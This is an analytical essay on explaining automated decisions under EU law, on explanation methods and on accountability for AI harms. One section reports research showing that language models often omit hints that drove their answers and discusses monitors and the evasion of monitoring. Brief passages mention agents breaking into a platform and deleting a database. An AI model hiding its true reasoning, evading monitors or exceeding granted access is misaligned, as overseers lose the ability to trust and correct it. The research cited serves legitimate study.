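None of this would help if the credit agency could say that the lender decides, while the lender says that it doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. OQ, a German borrower, was in roughly that position after being refused a loan and asking the credit agency SCHUFA about the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in making, carrying out or ending a contract, a test quoted by the law firm Michalsons. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties in Article 22 then fall on the agency as well as the lender.

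The same reasoning might apply to a company whose score an insurer follows almost automatically. It probably does not apply to a score that a doctor weighs along with an examination and a blood test, though the court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A separate 2016 directive, not the GDPR, governs how police, prosecutors and criminal courts handle data for criminal cases. Its right of access does not mention the logic of automated decisions, so defendants have weaker European rights to an explanation than phone customers do.

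The GDPR rules may still change. The European Commission's proposed amendments included a rewrite of Article 22. They were under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that member states appeared to have dropped the rewrite from an early compromise. The states agreed their position in October, and Rudl expected the Parliament to have its own by February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

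### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation, whether or not the decision is fully automated. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

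This could help a defendant whose judge read a risk score and then made up their own mind. But it requires less explanation of the machine than the GDPR does. A court could perhaps comply by stating that a high score led the judge to look more closely at the case, and that the judge relied on the charge and a missed hearing. It is unclear whether the court would also have to explain why the score was high, which it may not know.

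Article 86 also covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), apart from critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, systems that set health insurance prices, and systems for emergency triage. It does not include a ward alarm that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. EU and national law can make exceptions, and the right does not apply where another EU law already provides it. An essay published by the research programme AlgoSoc concludes that the right may have limited practical impact alongside the GDPR. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. That reading is sensible, but no court has confirmed it.

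It is not certain that anyone can use the right yet. Osborne Clarke's (2026) marked-up text of the amended Act leaves Article 86 on its original start date, but the delay to December 2027 also covers the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk. The likelier reading seems to be that no system is legally high-risk before then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to, though the amendment does not say this explicitly. Two national courts have already asked the CJEU about the article. One of the cases, described in Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025), began when a Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer demanded to know how the company's software had calculated the fees. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, thought neither case could succeed on Article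 86, "at least not yet".

### A score that anyone can add up

The law leaves the method of explanation to the company. The simplest method is to use a model that needs no separate explanation.

Suppose a court uses a score for the risk of rearrest. A defendant who is not young and has no prior arrests scores 10, one who is young with no prior arrests scores 20, one who is not young but has prior arrests scores 30, and one who is young with prior arrests scores 60. The court treats anyone at 50 or above as high-risk. The score can be written as a points card that starts at 10, adds 20 for prior arrests, adds 10 for youth, and adds another 20 if both apply. A young defendant with prior arrests can check the arithmetic by hand and see that, oddly, the two facts add 50 points together but only 20 and 10 separately, and a lawyer might want to ask the developer why.

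A model of this kind is interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. One example in use is the score that SCHUFA introduced in March 2026, which consumers can calculate themselves (Fiedler 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). SCHUFA had earlier refused to disclose its weightings to OQ. It now awards points on twelve criteria, which add up to a total between 100 and 999, and companies see the same total as the consumer. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about a quarter of the companies that had used the older industry scores have adopted the new one, and half are expected to by the end of 2026.

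The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), collected complaints from people whose rating had fallen although nothing in their finances had changed. One called the drop neither transparent nor justified. The change of method may explain some of these complaints, since PwC Legal warns that the old percentages and the new points are not comparable and that 98.5 per cent does not become 985. Complaints are also weak evidence of how most consumers feel. Still, these ones point to a limit of points cards, because a consumer can confirm that the points add up without knowing why a criterion deserves the points it carries.

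### Dividing up the score

Many models are too complicated to write as a points card. For these, a company can use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. One popular method comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), treating the model's inputs as the players and its score as the winnings.

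In the toy example, the defendant's score of 60 is 50 points above the baseline of 10, and the method has to divide those 50 points between arrests and youth. It adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order:

- If the arrests come first, they raise the score from 10 to 30, which is 20 points. If they come second, they raise it from 20 to 60, which is 40. The average is 30.
- If youth comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 20, which is 10 points. If it comes second, it raises it from 30 to 60, which is 30. The average is 20.

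The Shapley shares are therefore 30 for the arrests and 20 for youth, and they add up to exactly 50. For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that excludes i. The last bracket is the change in the score v from adding i to S. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, both fractions are ½, which gives the averages above.

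Thirty inputs have more than a billion possible groups, so software usually estimates the shares or uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to substitute a value, often one taken from another person. This may produce impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with convictions going back thirty years, and the shares then depend partly on the model's output for people who could not exist.

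### What would have changed the result

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell proposed that the company tell the person what would have had to be different for the result to change, rather than divide up the score. The company might tell the toy defendant, "Without the prior arrests, you would have scored 20."

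To find such a statement for a complicated model, software searches for an imaginary person x′ who is as similar as possible to the real person x but gets the desired score y′. It does this by minimising

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model and d measures how different the two people are. The weight λ sets how much it matters to hit the desired score, and the software raises it until the score is close enough. None of this requires publishing the model, which is why the idea appeals to companies with trade secrets. It is also very close to what the CJEU later suggested might be enough for CK.

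Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The toy statement serves the first two purposes fairly well. If the arrests belong to someone else with the same name, the defendant learns that correcting the record would bring the score below 50. But the statement doesn't help the defendant get a better decision next time, because a person cannot undo an arrest.

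There is usually more than one counterfactual. "If you had been older, you would have scored 30" is also true, and that score is also below the cut-off. A defendant who hears only about the arrests may never learn that youth was equally decisive. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals, but a company that gives only one can choose which one the defendant hears.

### Different explanations, all correct

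The toy score is simple enough to show how correct methods can give different answers about the same person.

| Method of counting | Prior arrests | Youth |
|---|---|---|
| Points each adds to someone with neither | 20 | 10 |
| Shapley shares | 30 | 20 |
| Points lost if this defendant lacked it | 40 | 30 |
| Shapley shares, compared with other young defendants | 40 | 0 |

Every row is calculated from the same four scores, but the rows differ because of the extra 20 points for being young and having arrests. The first row leaves those points out, the Shapley shares split them evenly, and the third row counts them twice. In the last row the baseline is a young defendant without arrests, so the explanation omits youth, although a 40-year-old with the same record would have scored half as much.

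Nobody has such a table for a real model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on several models and four datasets, one of which came from defendants scored with COMPAS. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, in what order, and even whether an input had pushed the prediction up or down. The data scientists in the study had no principled way to choose between the methods, and many relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew.

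More than one of the methods can be right even when they disagree, as the toy score shows. This complicates a legal duty to describe the principles "actually applied", because a company could run several methods and present the explanation that looks best in court without saying anything false. A company can also manipulate an explanation so that a model seems to rely on harmless inputs when it does not. An authority that doubts an explanation should have its own staff produce another from the model itself, using a method and baseline written down in advance.

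Some explanations do not even describe the model accurately. Programs that read medical images often come with heat maps, which colour the parts of the image that supposedly mattered. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested such methods by scrambling what the model had learned, which should completely change any map that reflects how the model works. Some maps hardly changed, which suggests that they were mostly tracing the edges in the picture. *Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods and found that all of them were worse than a radiologist at marking where the disease was. This could mean that the maps misrepresent the model or that the model relies on the wrong part of the image, and a doctor at the screen cannot tell which.

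Counterfactuals have an advantage here because anyone with access to the model can test them. If a company claims that CK would have passed with different data, a court can have the model run on that data. The test confirms only a fact about the model. Deleting the arrests from the toy defendant's file lowers the score from 60 to 20 without changing how likely the defendant is to be arrested again.

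### When the model explains itself

Large language models can write out their reasoning in plain words before they answer. An insurer's reviewer or a doctor could read this reasoning and pass it on to the patient. It might make other methods of explanation unnecessary, but only if it reflects what drove the answer, a property that researchers call faithfulness.

To test whether an explanation is true, researchers usually use a kind of counterfactual, changing the input and checking whether the explanation accounts for any change in the output. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to answer A on new questions, and they wrote confident justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern.

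In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise on models trained to reason at length. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left this out than when it included it. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2 per cent of cases.

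Both models are now obsolete, so the percentages don't describe current systems. The test also concerns influences that a model can absorb without working anything out. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is much more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it, because the model then has to reason in writing. Consistent with this, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that monitors given a model's reasoning caught misbehaviour much better than those given only its actions and answers, and that longer reasoning generally helped.

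So the model's written reasoning can help reveal a problem, but it is much weaker evidence that there was none. This matters in medicine and law because the influences people worry about most, such as a patient's race or a defendant's address, can affect an answer without step-by-step reasoning. An insurer that copies a model's reasoning into a refusal letter can't be confident that the letter describes what was "actually applied". It would do better to run the same case many times with and without the suspect fact and compare the answers. Many runs are necessary because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

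Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to avoid relying on the model's own account of them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing and learned to do the arithmetic separately.

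Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it traced a simplified copy of part of the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey also tested whether models can report on their own internal states, by planting a concept in a model's activity and asking whether it noticed anything. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, correctly identified the planted concept about 20 per cent of the time. That ability is remarkable for a machine, but it is too unreliable to serve as evidence in court. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and nobody can assume that the failures or successes carry over to a newer model without repeating the tests.

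### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that high-stakes decisions should not depend on post-hoc explanations at all. She made the case in her 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A black box here means a model that is either too complicated for people to follow or secret.

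Her central argument is that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, while any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90 per cent of defendants, it misdescribes the model's treatment of the other 10 per cent, and no defendant knows which group they are in. This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model. A counterfactual is narrower and can be perfectly true of one person, but it can also leave out part of the reason for the decision, as it did for the toy defendant.

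Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful facts, such as age and number of arrests. One of her examples is a set of rules that predicts rearrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which may draw on more than a hundred pieces of information.

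Larger studies support the same conclusion. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2017), Jiaming Zeng, Berk Ustun and Rudin tested simple scoring systems on the records of 33,796 prisoners released in fifteen American states. The systems performed about as well as the best complex methods. Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues, who have no stake in Rudin's methods, reviewed 71 medical studies in *A Systematic Review Shows No Performance Benefit of Machine Learning over Logistic Regression for Clinical Prediction Models* (2019). Machine learning looked better than logistic regression in the comparisons with a high risk of bias, but the average difference was zero in the 145 comparisons with a low risk.

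Rudin argues that people buy black boxes partly because it is hard for companies to charge for a model that fits on an index card. SCHUFA's new score suggests that a company can publish the points its score assigns and stay in business, though SCHUFA mainly sells the data behind them.

### London's case for tested accuracy

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends nearly the opposite view for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it works. Evidence that patients get better justifies these prescriptions. London sees no reason to hold software to a stricter standard, and thinks regulators should require that a system be carefully tested for accuracy in a specific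 use.

He also argues that medical explanations are often wrong, and that preferring treatments with a good explanation can therefore do harm. For example, doctors expected certain drugs to save lives after a heart attack because the drugs suppress irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported by Debra Echt and colleagues in 1991, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo.

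The best evidence for London's position comes from medical images. Nobody can write a points card for a mammogram, because its data are pixels, not the tables of meaningful facts that Rudin discusses. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 detected cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.0 without, and radiologists had 44 per cent fewer scans to read with AI. A health service that rejected the system because no one can fully explain its scores would give up both the extra detections and the reduced workload.

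But a test's value depends on what it measures. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A neural network was the most accurate. A cruder model that people could read had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This is absurd as medical advice, but the pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had put pneumonia patients with asthma straight into intensive care and the treatment had saved them. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and the team decided not to use it. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those records contained the same pattern.

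London has a good answer, which is that the test was the wrong one. The hospitals wanted to know what would happen if they used the model to send people home, and a trial would have shown this. But then "tested accuracy" has to mean a result from something like the MASAI trial, not a high score on old records. Even results from new patients may not hold at another hospital. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to find pneumonia on X-rays. Its AUC was 0.93 on new images from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, but 0.82 at a different hospital. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, and pneumonia rates differed a lot between hospitals.

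London's argument is also about medicine, where the patient and the doctor normally want the same thing, unlike a defendant and a prosecutor. A defendant may object that the arrests on file are somebody else's, or that a court should not punish people for being young, and a risk score's accuracy across ten thousand defendants does not resolve either objection. To raise them, the defendant must know that the score used those facts and how much they counted. Simple models appear to predict rearrest about as well as complicated ones, so a court gives up little by insisting on a simple model, and Rudin seems right about criminal justice.

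For medical images, a good trial is more useful than a heat map. For predictions from ordinary patient records, a hospital should ask why it needs a black box, and should still insist on a trial. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was interpretable and still performed poorly, but anyone who read its list of inputs could have noticed that it included antibiotics. Experiments on whether explanations help doctors notice a machine's mistakes are not very encouraging.

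## What do general principles of responsibility leave unsettled?

An accurate explanation of a risk score may show that the arrests on a defendant's file belong to someone else, but it does not settle who must correct the file, how soon, or what the court owes the defendant for a week in jail. Published AI principles mostly leave these questions open too. Many amount to "organisations should be accountable for their AI systems", which few people would dispute, perhaps because it does not commit anyone to a specific action.

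### Six missing answers

Suppose a patient on a hospital ward deteriorates unnoticed and dies. The ward's alarm stayed silent because a data connection, run by a separate company, had stopped delivering blood results. Everyone involved agrees that organisations should be accountable for their AI systems. That agreement does not help the family until somebody answers six questions:

1. Who is accountable? The hospital, the alarm's developer and the company behind the data connection are all organisations, and each could deny that the alarm was "theirs".
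2. For which decision or outcome? The hospital may readily answer for buying the alarm, but not for three weeks of missing blood results, and still less for the death.
3. To whom? The developer answers to the hospital under their contract, but the family may have to wait for a court or a regulator to ask.
4. By what standard? The alarm might have to match its advertised accuracy, or do better than nurses working without it. It could pass one test and fail the other.
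5. With what consequence and remedy? A fine punishes the hospital but pays the family nothing. A survey of the idea of accountability by Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, lists four remedies: putting the error right, punishing those responsible, paying compensation, and making sure that it does not happen again.
6. With what information and authority? Someone who cannot see the alarm's logs or switch it off can apologise for it but can do little else.

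Accountability is explicit when a rule answers all six questions in advance. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) has an overlapping list: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. Lechterman also asks by what standards. The sixth question matters because, without it, the first five answers could make a night nurse accountable for everything. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor as arguing that accountability is coherent only if the same party has both knowledge and control.

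### Two clauses

For a court that uses risk scores before trial, the sentence might become:

> A judge who has seen a risk score and detains a defendant must give written reasons, including the weight the score carried. If the defendant asks, a higher court must review the reasons within 48 hours and may order release. The state pays a fixed sum for each day a defendant spends in jail because of a mistake in the file. The developer must show the defence and both courts every input and its weight. The head of the court service answers to the judicial council for the score itself. He or she must test its accuracy every year on the court's own cases, publish the result, and withdraw the score if its accuracy falls below the level the council has fixed, and may suspend it at any time.

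A hospital needs a different one:

> The medical director answers to the hospital's board and the health regulator for the choice of alarm, its threshold and its data connections. Each month the director must count, from patients' records, how many patients deteriorated and how many of them the alarm caught. If the alarm caught fewer than 70 per cent, the director must repair it or switch it off within a week and inform the regulator. If the alarm does not sound because a component has failed, the hospital must explain this to the patient or family and compensate them for the harm, whoever was at fault. The hospital may then recover the money from the supplier. Suppliers must hand over their logs within five days of a request. Nurses and doctors are not responsible for faults they could not have detected.

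The figures are invented, and people will disagree about them, but they will be disagreeing about something definite. Writing the clauses also exposes choices that are easy to miss in the general sentence. Punishing judges for individual rulings would threaten their independence, so the judge in the first clause answers only through the appeal, and someone else has to answer for the score. Under the second clause, an alarm that meets the standard may still miss 30 of every 100 deteriorating patients. If no component failed, their families get nothing, though a more generous hospital could choose to compensate them.

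*Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), by Brent Mittelstadt, gives reasons to doubt that principles turn into such clauses by themselves. It compares AI with medicine, which also has broad principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. Mittelstadt argued that these principles work in medicine because doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe the patient a duty to pursue it. Doctors also have long-established professional norms, tested methods for applying principles to cases, and courts and medical boards that can punish them. AI developers had none of these. They mostly owed their duties to an employer, and no board could bar them from the profession. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

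The argument is stronger for developers than for the judges and doctors who use their products, because judges and doctors already answer to someone. It has weakened since 2019 because the EU has put legal duties on developers, although the main ones do not apply yet. But Mittelstadt's comparison still explains a good deal, including why a medical board can discipline the doctor on the ward but has no power over the company whose data connection failed.

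### Why nobody comes forward

Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Three died as a result. After the first accident at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the manufacturer's engineers told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into use, and within weeks it gave another patient a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, and the machine's operator then worked out how to reproduce the fault, which appeared when the operator corrected an entry on the screen very quickly. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed these events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

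Helen Nissenbaum used the case in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* to explain why people so seldom answer for harm caused by computers. She identified four barriers to accountability, and *Therac-25*, a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, applies them to the machine.

The first is the problem of many hands, which also arose with the Ariane 5 rocket. The Therac-25's software contained errors. Earlier machines had some of the same errors, but they also had physical locks that prevented an overdose. The manufacturer left these locks out of the Therac-25. On the day of the first Tyler accident, the hospital's equipment for watching and hearing the patient was not working. The operator at the keyboard was closest to the harm but had made none of these decisions. Nissenbaum thought the most visible cause of an accident is often far from the decision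 that mattered, as it was here.

Her second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. If all large programs contain errors, each error looks like bad luck that comes with "a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, think machine learning has made this excuse more plausible, because such systems have an error rate even when they work as intended. They imagine a skin-cancer detector that is 94 per cent accurate in tests and in use. Its developers can tell each patient with a missed tumour that some misses were expected. If accuracy later falls, they can call the fall a bug. Both explanations hide the fact that someone decided 94 per cent was good enough and someone was supposed to watch for a fall.

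People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet caused the death but intended nothing. The Dutch tax authority made a similar argument after its automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that its staff had not understood the model well. Reed and colleagues report that the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, because an organisation that deploys such a system and acts on its output takes on responsibility for it.

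The last barrier, ownership without liability, is more a business practice than a confusion. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products and use their licences to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Cooper and colleagues add that some developers cite trade secrets to refuse independent audits, so they also use their property rights to withhold evidence. This barrier seems the easiest to remove by law, since a legislature can make the disclaimers unenforceable, whereas the problem of many hands would remain even if every company behaved well.

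### Suppliers of suppliers

When Nissenbaum wrote, companies typically sold finished programs on disks. Each time someone uses a modern AI product, it may instead rely on services that other companies run on their own computers. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes exam-monitoring software for universities that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. If the recognition works badly for some groups of students, the exam software has the same fault, and neither the university nor the software company can fix it.

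Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each company can see of its supply chain. A hospital knows its supplier and perhaps the supplier's supplier, but probably nobody further away. A model's developer does not know all the ways customers will use it, and customers do not know how it was trained. A proper risk assessment requires both kinds of knowledge, so perhaps no single company can carry one out.

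The large providers also have most of the bargaining power. A cloud company with millions of customers depends little on any one of them, while a customer may be unable to operate without the cloud. The providers can therefore offer standard terms that let them change or withdraw a service when they like and disclaim responsibility for its effects. Cobbe and colleagues complained that the proposed EU AI Act would make this worse, because a customer who put a general system to a new use would take on duties about its training that only the original developer could fulfil. The July 2026 amendment addresses part of this complaint by giving the original developer duties of its own.

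Better disclosure would help only up to a point. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the organisation using an AI system may not know of a risk: the supplier keeps it confidential, the supplier has not noticed it, or it arises only when several companies' products work together. Disclosure rules can address secrecy but cannot reveal risks nobody knows about, so someone has to test the assembled system where it will run, which for a hospital alarm means on the ward. Even basic information about who supplies whom is often missing, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes documentation of these relationships as relatively underdeveloped.

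British financial regulation offers a way around the imbalance of power. A bank that outsources its computing must make sure the supplier discloses anything likely to affect the service materially, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the bank, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. According to Reed and colleagues, suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. One hospital could not negotiate such terms with a large cloud company, but if a health regulator required them of every hospital, the company would have to accept them or lose the whole market.

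### Is there a responsibility gap?

So far, the difficulty has been finding the responsible people, but Andreas Matthias argued that there may be none. He started from how we ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. An operator is responsible for the result when a machine does what its manual describes, but not when it explodes or its brakes fail, because nobody can fairly be held responsible for something they could not control.

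Controlling a machine requires being able to predict, at least roughly, what it will do. But a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) concluded that neither can be morally responsible or liable for that behaviour. Society would have to either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

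Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021):

- A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm. This was Matthias's concern.
- A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot explain their own conduct, like a doctor who followed a score and cannot say why.
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, like a defendant whose court does not know how the score works.
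- An active responsibility gap exists when designers and users do not know or do not care enough about their duties to prevent harm in the first place.

Distinguishing the gaps matters because they have different causes, and some have little to do with machine learning. A secret points-based scoresheet could leave a defendant without an explanation, just as a neural network could.

Critics reply that there is no responsibility gap, because people chose to build the system and to use it. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a gap would result from human decisions about who answers for what, and that people could decide differently. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that deletes a company's working database. People gave the system permission to delete things, designed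 its training and approved its use, and calling it "autonomous" draws attention away from them.

This reply is right about most real cases. A person who leaves the gate open for a dangerous dog is at fault even if they could not predict whom it would bite. Similarly, a hospital that installs an unpredictable system without testing it is at fault for taking the risk. But choosing to use such a system is not always wrong. Suppose the hospital tested its alarm thoroughly, checked it every month and switched it off at the first sign of trouble, but one patient died before that sign appeared. Nobody did anything wrong, and it would be unfair to blame the medical director.

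A small culpability gap therefore remains, though it is not unique to AI, since patients sometimes die after careful surgery. It is also less harmful than Matthias feared, because the family can still receive an explanation and compensation, and the hospital can still repair the alarm, even if nobody deserves blame. Matthias's emphasis later changed. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". That complaint is about power, so it fits Nissenbaum's fourth barrier better than the problem of unpredictable machines.

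### Agents that choose their own means

AI agents revived the argument in 2026. A user sets a goal, and the agent decides how to reach it. It can recruit other agents, and it can send messages or make payments without asking. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who expects a single task to pass through thousands of subagents, so that nobody can easily reconstruct what happened. Medsker and Virmani add that agents act faster than people can intervene, and that the law is still written for a sequence of human decisions.

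The law has rules for tools that fail and employees who misbehave. But Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for both human agents and machines usually depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the person in charge took. If nobody could foresee what an AI agent would do, its user might escape liability despite having chosen to use it. Matthias's responsibility gap would then have practical consequences.

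Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain propose borrowing from medieval English law on animals to classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether an identifiable owner controls them. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, which may do minor harm that its owner has to put right. A system that prioritises emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs stricter rules but still has an owner who can pay. Low-risk models that are freely copied are like foxes, which people largely tolerate. Dangerous agents that nobody controls are like wolves, which medieval England set out to eliminate.

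The comparison is helpful because it makes ownership a condition of releasing a dangerous agent. Farrar's example of a wolf is less convincing. The agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in 2026 belonged to OpenAI and were working on a test it had set, though what they did surprised the company. They were closer to a pit bull that had slipped its lead and whose owner was easy to find.

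Someone must also decide how badly an agent has to perform before its owner is held responsible. Reed and colleagues suggest that an agent should do at least as well as a human in the same situation, which other members of the profession could judge. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar test, that of a careful and competent human driver. The standard is workable, but an agent could meet it on average and still make a serious error. It might book ten thousand appointments as accurately as a clerk and then cancel a whole ward's chemotherapy in one night. A hospital would need a separate limit for errors that no clerk would make.

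Cranefield and Oren propose that agents keep records, demand accounts from one another and change their plans as a result. This could make a long chain of subagents easier to trace, but it should not replace logs that the agents cannot write or edit, because an agent's account of its own reasons may be as unfaithful as the written reasoning of other language models.

AI agents mostly change the answer to the second of the six questions. A person who cannot approve every step an agent takes can hardly answer for each decision, so a rule has to assign responsibility for the outcome and for choosing what the agent may do. For example, a medical director could answer for every appointment the agent cancels and for the decision to let it cancel more than five at once.

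### Should someone answer in advance?

The case for explicit accountability is strongest where the state uses force or a doctor can injure someone. A jail term involves both a prediction about the defendant and the state's claim that it has the right to lock that person up. Lechterman reports the view that accountability is the "essence" of democracy because it lets people subject to coercive power restrain it. Defendants and patients need reasons from someone who can still change the decision or stop the treatment.

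An organisation can name a junior official as the person responsible, give them no time and no access to the system, and dismiss them when something goes wrong. Kroll favours making leaders explicitly responsible because it gives them a motive to prevent failures anywhere in the organisation, but warns that this too can turn into scapegoating. Experiments can partly settle whether a human who signs off on a machine's output has real control. At the drafting stage, the best protection is to name someone who controls the budget and can switch the system off, and to treat the appointment as void if they lack either power.

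Another argument concerns incentives. Suppose missing blood results cause £100,000 of harm to patients in an average year. The company that runs the data connection could prevent this with an automatic check costing £20,000. The hospital could prevent it only by having staff compare records by hand, which would cost £200,000. If the hospital is liable, it will pay the £100,000 rather than spend twice that on prevention, and patients will continue to suffer. If the data company is liable, it will install the check. If neither is liable, the patients bear the loss.

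In theory, the hospital could pay the data company to install the check, and both would gain. But the hospital may not know that the check is possible, and a large supplier may refuse to change its standard contract. The law therefore has to assign the loss to the right party from the start. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

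People who have to pay for harm may also protect themselves in ways that help nobody. American soldiers once could not sue over their treatment in military hospitals, while their families could. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference in *Defensive Medicine* (2019) and found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. That is a real cost, though smaller than many doctors' complaints suggest. With AI, doctors might protect themselves by following every alert, because ignoring one would look careless afterwards.

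Judges are tempted to detain people because the public will learn of the mistake if someone they release commits a murder, whereas nobody can prove that a person they detained would have stayed out of trouble. A rule that makes judges answer only for mistaken releases will lead them to detain too many people, so the court clause also requires reasons for detention and a quick appeal.

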